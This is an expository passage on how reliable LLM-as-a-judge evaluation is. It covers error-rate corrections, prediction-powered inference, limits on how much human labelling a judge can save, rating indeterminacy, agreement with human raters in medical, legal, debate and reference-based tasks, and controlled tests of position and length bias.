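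This judge's raw pass rate is too high when a system's true rate is below two-thirds and too low when it is above. It also shrinks differences, so a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 7 points. The correction undoes both effects but magnifies random error. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the correction divides by 0.2, which makes any error in the observed rate five times as large.

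In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a small sample that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² · *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² · *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* judged responses, and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *q*₁ is estimated from *m*₁ good responses, and the specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ bad ones.

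Suppose the judge rates 10,000 responses and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. About 86 of the 200 will be good and 114 bad. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 36% to 50%. The interval for the raw rate, 49% to 51%, is narrower but excludes the true value. About 96% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge rate another 10,000 responses would barely reduce it.

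In this case the developer would do better to ignore the judge, because the 200 human labels alone estimate the pass rate to within 6.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge can be more precise than the same number of human labels. When both are 90%, the corrected judge is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%.

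Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For Chatbot Arena, they used a tenth of the human votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates. Correcting for these errors removed most of the bias from the win rates of six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

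A judge's error rates can differ between systems, so reusing one system's rates for another is risky. Suppose two assistants both give good answers 60% of the time, but B's bad answers are more polished, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. With a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, the judge passes 62% of A's answers and 70% of B's. A developer who corrects both scores with the average specificity of 0.7 gets 53.3% and 66.7%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 13.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that, on engineering questions judged by Mistral Large, both the raw scores and a shared correction substantially exaggerated the difference between two models. In some other comparisons the raw difference was accurate, but only because the judge's biases on the two models happened to cancel.

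Estimating error rates separately for each system fixes this but requires more human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a related remedy within a single system by letting the judge's error rates differ between groups of that system's responses.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

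estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 50% of the large sample. On the 200 responses with both labels, it passes 104 (52%) and people pass 90 (45%). People are 7 points stricter, so PPI subtracts 7 points from 50% and estimates a human pass rate of 43%. The human labels alone would have given 45%. The PPI estimate is lower because the judge passed more of the small sample than of the large one, which suggests that the small sample was slightly better than average. The method also works for scores on a scale.

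A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. At the best weight, the average is never less precise than the estimate from the human labels alone (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). The methods compare as follows for the judge in the running example.

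| Method, with 10,000 judged responses where a judge is used | Human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 200 | ±7.3 points |
| PPI | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ at the best weight | 200 | ±5.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 400 | ±4.8 points |

The error-rate correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, and discards the direct evidence they provide about the pass rate. But it allows the human labels to come from an older or easier set of responses. Suppose 70% of the responses in the labelled set were good, against 43% in the new one. The judge would pass 69% of the labelled set, 1 point less than people would, so PPI would add 1 point to the raw 50% and report 51%. The error-rate correction would still give 43%, provided the judge treats good and bad responses the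 same way in both sets. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, and present it as a reason to prefer the error-rate correction. PPI is the better choice when the developer can label a random sample of the new responses, because it then needs no assumption about how the judge makes mistakes.

Most versions of PPI assume that early results don't affect which items are labeled next. A leaderboard may use early results to collect more votes on the closest contests, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to this case. Choosing comparisons well helps little if the judge's bias remains. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to find the top few candidates with 120 comparisons by a Llama model. The basic method found 50% of them. Better-chosen comparisons raised this to 51%, correcting for bias raised it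 to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

### A limit on the labels a judge can save

In the table, 200 human labels plus a judge are nearly as useful as 400 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that a developer can't expect much more than this when the judge is no better than the system it evaluates.

Their argument starts from the correlation, *r*, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many responses the judge rates, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − *r*²). They then show that *r*² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it rates. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

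For example, suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken, *r*² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. At worst, it accepts all 1,000 answers, which is also right 900 times but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

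The proof assumes that true verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. If the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI only. The most important condition is that judging is about as hard as answering. Checking whether a reply includes a phone number is far easier than solving the customer's problem, so a judge could save much more human labeling on that check. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

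In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier approached 2 for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. Although these models are now old, the argument still applies whenever an older model judges a stronger new one, because it depends on how the judge compares with the system.

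High agreement does not overcome the limit, because agreement due to chance alone does not reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can also misrank systems. It can overestimate one system's score by up to 15 points and underestimate another's by up to 15, enough to reverse a true gap of almost 30 points. In an extreme case, a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. The best system then disagrees with the judge most often and is ranked last.

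### When more than one verdict is defensible

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, where a single rater would accept more than one verdict on a response. For example, a rater who sees a sarcastic "Well done, genius" without context could reasonably accept either "toxic" or "friendly" as the label. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater is sure of one verdict, but the raters' verdicts differ.

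Most studies make raters choose one label even when they would accept more than one. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" fits, 50% think only "not toxic" fits, and 30% would accept both. If the raters who accept both always choose "not toxic", 20% of the labels will be "toxic". An LLM judge with the same 20/50/30 split that always chooses "toxic" when both labels fit will answer "toxic" 50% of the time, so it will appear to disagree with the raters. A judge with a quite different split could match the human labels, depending on which label it chooses when both fit. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

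One recommendation is to ask each rater for a "response set", meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. The person who uses the ratings can then decide how to handle unclear cases. A children's website might remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, while a newspaper's comment section might remove only clear cases.

Across 11 rating tasks, researchers asked language models for both forced choices (a single label) and response sets (every label the model would accept). The models differed widely in how they resolved unclear cases. In rating the fluency of summaries, a model that had chosen the negative label also accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked second from last. When response sets were used to measure agreement on which comments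 to remove, Mistral Small was best and Claude was 30% worse.

The datasets in that comparison contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how often a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. When that was rare, selecting judges by KL divergence, which compares the full distributions of human and model choices, worked almost as well as using response sets. The advantage of response sets became clear once roughly 20% to 30% of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The experiments show that forced choices can be badly misleading, but they don't measure how often this happens with real raters.

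The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. For an existing dataset, a developer can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets on about 100 items and use them to estimate how raters resolve unclear cases. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Without such a step, correcting a judge's pass rate with forced-choice labels also reproduces the raters' tendency to pass or fail unclear cases.

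## Agreement with human raters on written responses

In the best-known study, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That figure applies to one kind of task and one way of handling ties. Later studies have found agreement ranging from very low to near-perfect, sometimes with the same judge.

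### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

For MT-Bench, six models answered the two-part questions, and human labellers cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen rater, or two different raters, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it in two ways. One kept only the comparisons where both sides picked a winner. The other counted a tie as a third verdict, and a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie. For the first question in each conversation, the results were:

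| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Count a tie as a third verdict | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The "over 80%" figure comes from the top row. With ties included, GPT-4 disagreed with a human rater on about a third of comparisons, and two human raters disagreed with each other about as often.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. When weaker models picked a winner, they agreed with people's Chatbot Arena votes about as often as GPT-4 did, but they picked one far less often. Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and the raters rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so a test with more mismatched pairs would produce a higher average. The average is also a poor guide to how well a judge handles any one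 kind of question, since GPT-4 often accepted wrong maths answers.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Many of the original votes may have been careless, or GPT-4 may have been persuasive. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to show some raters an equally fluent argument for the other answer.

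Agreement with human raters on MT-Bench has barely risen in three years, even though models have improved. In the tests by Norman and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85%, the same as GPT-4, although the two studies may have treated the judge's own ties differently. The raters' inconsistency explains much of the lack of progress. If two raters agree 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each picks the better answer about 89% of the time. A judge that was never wrong would then agree with a rater only 89% of the time, so a better model could improve on GPT-4's agreement by at most 4 points.

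### Rankings of whole systems

AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its developers checked the judge against 20,000 human annotations. The judge favoured longer answers, so making a model wordier could raise its score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length.

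According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, the correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.93 to 0.98, which means the sum of squared differences in rank fell by about 70%. But the Arena's voters and AlpacaEval's judge never rated the same responses, so the correlation doesn't measure whether they agree on individual responses. Models on a large public leaderboard also differ widely in quality, which makes them easy to rank.

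*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on both individual items and system rankings, using the same data. Four auditors at Brazil's federal court of accounts graded 812 pairs of a search query and a legal document as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Three language models, each with two prompts, then graded the same pairs. Item-level agreement was poor, with kappas between 0.32 and 0.53, and the models' grades were too generous. Yet ranking 15 search systems by the models' grades often gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the auditors' combined grades. Kendall's tau was often above 0.90, meaning that the two rankings put more than 95% of pairs of systems in the same order. Some of the models' rankings were closer to the combined human ranking than one auditor's was, even though that auditor's grades had contributed to it.

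This worked for measures that score a system higher for putting relevant documents near the top of its results. It worked less well for precision and recall, which count how many relevant documents the first ten results contain. A likely reason is that the models tend to mark borderline documents as relevant, which changes those counts directly.

Agreement between LLM judges on a ranking is weaker evidence than agreement with human raters, because judges can agree on a ranking that people would reject. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 models for harmful social behaviour, such as flattering users or failing to tell a confused user that they are talking to an AI. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the ranking almost unchanged, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.96. But the models' violation rates ranged from 14% to 67%,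 so widely spread that even a fairly inaccurate judge could rank them.

### Medical text

Agreement on individual responses varies so much between tasks that a figure from one task is a poor guide to agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels. The models were reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and results depended on the quality being evaluated, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

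Medicine has the largest body of recent evidence. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues collected results from studies that reported one of three common measures.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The 0.88 is for judging the quality of medical images. The highest kappa for text was 0.87, for GPT-4o-mini rating personalised advice on living longer. These figures probably overstate how well LLM judges agree with humans in general, because researchers have less reason to publish a study that depends on an LLM judge if the judge fails its check against human raters. The figures are also mostly for older models, and GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review.

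Judges did well when they had specific statements to check. In one study, a judge matched experts 89% of the time on 13,290 factual statements from hospital records. Another judge matched experts 73% of the time on mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. GPT-4o's scores for the safety of counselling responses had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores. The subject alone doesn't explain the weaker agreement, since DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a different psychological safety rubric.

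Fluent medical language can also mislead a judge. Li and colleagues describe judges that confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones when checking diagnosis codes, and so overestimated a model's performance. In another study, judges' ratings of clinical summaries sometimes matched expert opinion less closely than scores from BERTScore, a much older program that measures how similar two texts are.

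In the most worrying result in the review, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 when it validated concepts that the researchers had altered. Some of the drop may be a base-rate effect, if nearly all the altered concepts were wrong. But a judge's main job is to catch errors, and testing it on mostly correct material gives little evidence of how well it does that.

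### Safety of replies to people with psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect when chatbots encourage a user's delusions. They turned 16 published case descriptions into user messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their answers agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

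Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with this consensus at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote it.

The best judge's kappa of 0.75 is not comparable with the human figure of 0.80, because the judge was compared with the consensus the raters reached after discussion, while the raters were compared with each other before it. If each rater's view prevailed in half of the discussions, each would differ from the consensus half as often as from the other rater, which gives a kappa of about 0.90. The gap between the best judge and a human rater would then be 0.15, not 0.05.

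Agreement also varied widely across the seven questions. For the three-judge vote, kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which a reader can check by looking for the suggestion. It was 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion. When a user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from green shadows, Llama advised them to consider a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". That reply clearly fails, but many others are harder to judge, such as one that shows sympathy by repeating the user's account. With only 64 replies per question, each kappa is imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

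Reese and colleagues developed the questions with psychologists and psychiatrists, but the two raters had no clinical training. The kappas therefore measure how well judges agree with careful lay readers who used a clinical checklist. Clinicians might apply the vaguer questions differently.

### Legal arguments and an unreliable human standard

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* that LLM judges are "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to argue how the court would rule. Three senior law students compared 60 of these arguments with the court's reasoning and scored how comprehensively each covered four legal steps. The LLM judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did the same.

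The three LLM judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues take this to mean that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

However, an alpha of 0.09 means there was very little agreement among the students for a judge to match. According to the paper, the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and alpha was low because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. That explains the low alpha, but the scores still can't separate the better arguments from the worse ones, because the students didn't agree on which arguments deserved a 4 and which a 5.

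The formulas for averaging raters give the highest correlation any judge could have reached. If a single student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only 0.48. The table compares the three real judges with some hypothetical ones.

| Compared with the students' average score | Correlation |
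|---|---|
| A judge that knew the true quality of every argument (calculated) | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 (observed) | 0.33 |
| A judge whose agreement with other judges comes only from seeing the quality that students rate (calculated) | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (observed) | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (observed) | 0.16 |
| A fourth student as reliable as the other three (calculated) | 0.14 |

On these figures, all three judges did at least as well as another law student would have. Their average correlation was 0.24, not far below the 0.31 expected if they had no shared pattern of their own, and with 60 arguments the difference could easily be chance.

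This calculation is rough because alpha counts it as disagreement when one student is stricter than another, even though strictness doesn't change how the average ranks the arguments. The students' reliability may therefore be higher than 0.09. If it were 0.2, a fourth student's correlation would be about 0.29, which only GPT-5.5 exceeds. So the correlations don't show whether the judges failed. A fair test would need more raters, or arguments that differ more in quality.

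Two other results are better evidence of a real difference. The judges gave their lowest scores to the third legal step under two of the three prompts, while the students were consistently hardest on the fourth, which asks whether restricting speech was necessary in a democratic society. These are averages over many scores, so random error affects them less. The judges also disagreed with each other on conciseness. Claude gave scores about half a point lower than the students did, and DeepSeek gave scores nearly half a point higher, so an argument's chance of reaching a fixed pass mark would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

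The judges and students ranked the three prompts in the same order by the quality of the arguments they produced. They also agreed at least 96% of the time on whether a legal step was present, but the steps were nearly always present, so always answering "yes" would have produced about the same agreement.

### Debate speeches

Debate speeches make a better test because far more people rated each one. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 speeches, each scored from 1 to 5 by 15 raters for an earlier IBM project. The speeches average about 600 words. The project transcribed 152 speeches by human experts, and six automatic systems produced the rest. The 23 LLM judges worked from the text, so the results don't cover delivery.

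Several judges agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did slightly better. Larger models tended to rank the speeches more like the raters' average, although OpenAI's o3 did poorly for such a capable model.

The scores themselves were often far from the human ones. Qwen gave the human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5 on average, as the raters did, but it scored machine-written speeches much lower than they did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the raters' average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate differences in quality, and that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out extremes. Smoothing can't explain this gap, because averaging over raters doesn't change the mean score of a whole group of speeches.

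The best judge depends on the purpose. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa with raters than the 70B version because the spread of its scores was closer to theirs, but it was worse at ranking the speeches. The 70B model is therefore the better choice for comparing systems, though a developer would need to recalibrate its scores before applying a pass mark set by people.

The researchers also had five of the best judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them higher than the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches. The judges' good record comes from human speeches and much weaker machine-written ones, so it is weak evidence that they can be trusted on fluent text from a modern model.

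### Checking answers against a reference

Agreement is much higher when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. In *ORCA* (Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues, 2025), 15 audio models answered questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Thirty-seven graduate students, researchers and professors scored the answers from 1 to 5. They worked mainly from text that included the question, a reference answer and an explanation of why the reference was right. They could listen to the recording if the text wasn't enough. The LLM judges received only text.

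The judges' Spearman correlations with the average human score ranged from 0.74 for Prometheus 2, a small model trained specifically for evaluation, to 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotators' alpha was 0.82, and each answer had about 2.7 ratings. By the method used for the legal scores, a perfect judge would reach about 0.96, so the best judges were close to the limit.

Part of this success comes from cleaning the data. Annotators flagged many questions as incomplete and many reference answers as wrong. After expert review, the researchers discarded 1,121 of the 3,580 rated answers, on which alpha had been only 0.59. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but everyday use will include flawed questions too. The scale also measures brevity as well as correctness. Its lowest score covers answers that are "irrelevant or too long", and a perfect score requires a short answer.

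Sedláček and colleagues also trained their own models on the human scores. The best reached 0.91, and unlike an ordinary judge, these models predict how much people will disagree. Each produces two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, that define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. After rescaling the ratings to that range,

mean = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

variance = *ab* / ((*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1))

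If *a* and *b* are both 10, the predicted ratings cluster around the middle. If both are 0.5, the mean is the same but the ratings cluster at the two ends. The predicted spread therefore shows how much raters disagree, which an average score does not. One answer in the data received ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, while another received 1, 3, 3 and 5. Both average about 3, but only the second needs another look, because its ratings vary so widely.

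### Which tasks produce high agreement

Differences in agreement between studies can come from the task, the judge or the raters. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the task because it uses one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, for several kinds of label. The texts were chatbots' replies to users who had challenged an earlier answer. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of those.

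| What the label records | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, judge and first expert |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply apologises | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Whether it sides with the user, resists or stays neutral | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whether it relies on its own authority, an outside expert's or the user's | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| What kind of support it offers | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Whether it keeps, softens, drops or replaces its claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |

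Both people and the judge easily find an explicit apology because it is there in the words, but telling a softened claim from an unchanged one takes interpretation. When the researchers merged the labels in the last row into two, keeping the claim or giving it up, both kappas rose to 0.67.

Alnasser and colleagues argue that the low kappas in the last row reflect a distinction that is hard for anyone, but their data suggest that the judge had an additional problem. When the two experts gave a reply the same one of the four labels, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, compared with 85% for the two merged labels. Similar kappas can therefore come from different mistakes, and checking the judge on cases where people agree is a simple way to tell these mistakes apart.

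Explicit criteria also help, even in expert fields. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find equations that describe scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini judged the equations using a fixed checklist for each problem, and it could run code to test them. Its kappa with the majority verdict of five experts was 0.82 for scientific validity and 0.84 for how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered. Both values are within the range for pairs of experts, although the judge had an advantage because it was compared with a majority rather than a single expert.

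The judge in that study, GPT-5.4-mini, was much weaker than some of the models it evaluated. When it tried to find the hidden equations itself, with less reasoning time, it scored 43%, compared with 72% for GPT-6. It could still judge GPT-6's attempts because it was given the hidden equation, which made judging far easier than solving.

The Brazilian auditors were experts too, but agreement with them was much lower. They received their guidelines orally at a meeting and had to decide whether a document was relevant or only partially relevant to a short query. This suggests that expertise matters less than precise criteria for both the raters and the judge, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

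The effect of language is just as hard to isolate. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) had judges compare definitions of new Korean words with a reference and mark them exact, partial or wrong. The judges agreed with one human rater 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. That kappa is well above the 0.32 to 0.53 for Portuguese legal search, but the Korean task had a reference answer. Neither study repeated its task in English, so the gap is little evidence of how either language affects agreement.

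How researchers collect human labels can affect agreement more than any of the factors above. Fernandes and colleagues describe two other Portuguese search collections with LLM-generated relevance labels. For one, researchers assessed a sample of documents by hand and found a kappa of 0.31 between their labels and the model's. For the other, an expert reviewed scores that the model had already assigned, and the review was fully consistent with them. The collections differ, but raters who can see a verdict tend to accept it unless it is plainly wrong. Developers testing whether a judge agrees with people should therefore collect the people's ratings before showing them the judge's.

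## Controlled experiments on what sways judges of written text

An agreement figure measures how often a judge and human raters differ, but doesn't explain why. To find a cause, researchers change one feature of a response, or of how the prompt presents it, and see whether the verdict changes.

### The order of the two responses

The simplest experiment shows the judge the same two responses twice, in opposite orders. If the judge must pick a winner each time, there are four possible results.

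| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Preferred X both times |
| Y | Y | Preferred Y both times |
| X | Y | Picked the first response both times |
| Y | X | Picked the second response both times |

A judge's preference is stable if it picks the same response after the two responses swap positions. Picking the same position both times means the judge chose a different response each time, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

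Flips are evidence of position bias only if they favour one position, because a judge that tossed a coin would also flip on half of all pairs. On pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs and the one shown first in both orders on only one, which is clearly a bias. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, which looks more like indecision with a slight lean toward the second.

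When a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, its flip rate is *f* + *s*, where *f* is the share of pairs on which it picks the first response both times and *s* is the share on which it picks the second both times. Many papers report position bias instead, which is the distance between the first position's win rate and 50%, or |*f* − *s*| / 2. A judge can therefore flip often and still show almost no position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b had an *f* of 11% and an *s* of 12%, giving a flip rate of 24% and a position bias of half a percentage point. GPT-5-mini had an *f* of 8% and an *s* of 40%, giving a flip rate of 49% and a position bias of 16 points.

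Earlier studies reported flip rates of 25% to 50%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found median flip rates of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. With built-in reasoning switched off, position bias on MT-Bench was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Rerunning a judge does not reveal this bias, and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 for consistency across identical reruns because it kept favouring the same position.

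A flip rate from one task also doesn't carry over to another. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, flipped on 13% of pairs from MT-Bench, 38% from JudgeBench and 79% from one of the test sets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). The favoured position can change with the prompt's layout too. Zarei and colleagues found that judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but leaned towards the second when the article came last. Developers should therefore test both orders on their own prompt template.

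The usual remedy, counting a flip as a tie, doubles the cost. A statistical alternative adds a term for position to the model that turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking:

log-odds that *i*, shown first, beats *j* = θᵢ − θⱼ + β

Here θ is the quality of each response or system, and β is the advantage of coming first. *DIAL* (2026) builds on models of this kind and estimates the order effect separately from how well the judges match people. A single β is only an approximation if the advantage varies with the difficulty of the pair.

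Zarei and colleagues tried a third remedy, in which the judge first writes an analysis of each summary on a given criterion and may then call the two equal. Compared with judging each criterion without either step, this cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But that baseline was often worse than asking which summary was better overall. Compared with the overall question, the remedy reduced disagreement in seven of eight settings and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 28% to 36% in the other. The judges also named the same winner in both orders far less often, on 9% to 29% of comparisons, down from 47% to 76% with the overall question. Most of the added consistency came from calling the summaries equal in both orders. That may be the right answer for such similar summaries, but nobody collected human ratings to check.

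Scoring one response at a time avoids bias from the order of the responses, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores or the criteria also affects the result. The paper's remedy is to average over several orders.

### Length

When the four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study compared first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The researchers then set a target of a tenth of the article's length and had each draft revised until its word count was within 10% of that target. After this, the longer summary won 57% of the time. The 17-point drop may not all be due to bias, because the extra words in the first drafts could also have added facts.

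*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of response pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for content. In the first set, the longer response has added filler, and a good judge should prefer the shorter one. In the second, the shorter response has had content removed, and a good judge should prefer the longer one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o came closest to this, while the Gemini and Llama judges tended to favour the longer response in both sets.

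Norman and colleagues report almost no length effect. For all 21 judges on MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, and they suggest that length bias has largely faded. The correlation is surprisingly low, since better answers are often longer and even an unbiased judge would therefore show some. One possible cause is that lengths and verdicts were mismatched when the responses swapped positions. *Judging the Judges* avoids this error by tracing each verdict back to the response that was actually longer. Until someone repeats the measurement that way, this result is weak evidence that current judges ignore length.

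Developers who can't control the length of the responses can correct for it afterwards. AlpacaEval's regression, mentioned earlier, has roughly this form:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = *m* + *b* × (difference in length) + *q*

Here *m* is the model's strength, *b* is the effect of length and *q* depends on the question. *RainbowPO* explains that setting the difference in length to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose a model's answers are 100 words longer than the baseline's and win 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds in the regression, the corrected log-odds are −0.09, or a win rate of 48%, so the model was ahead only because its answers were longer.

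The regression can estimate *b* only if the difference in length varies between questions. It also can't distinguish filler from useful detail, so if a model's longer answers really are more complete, the correction wrongly lowers the model's score.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

People often prefer longer answers too, so a judge that chooses them may be agreeing with human raters. If the aim is to match people, only the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share is bias. Measuring it requires human verdicts on the same altered pairs.

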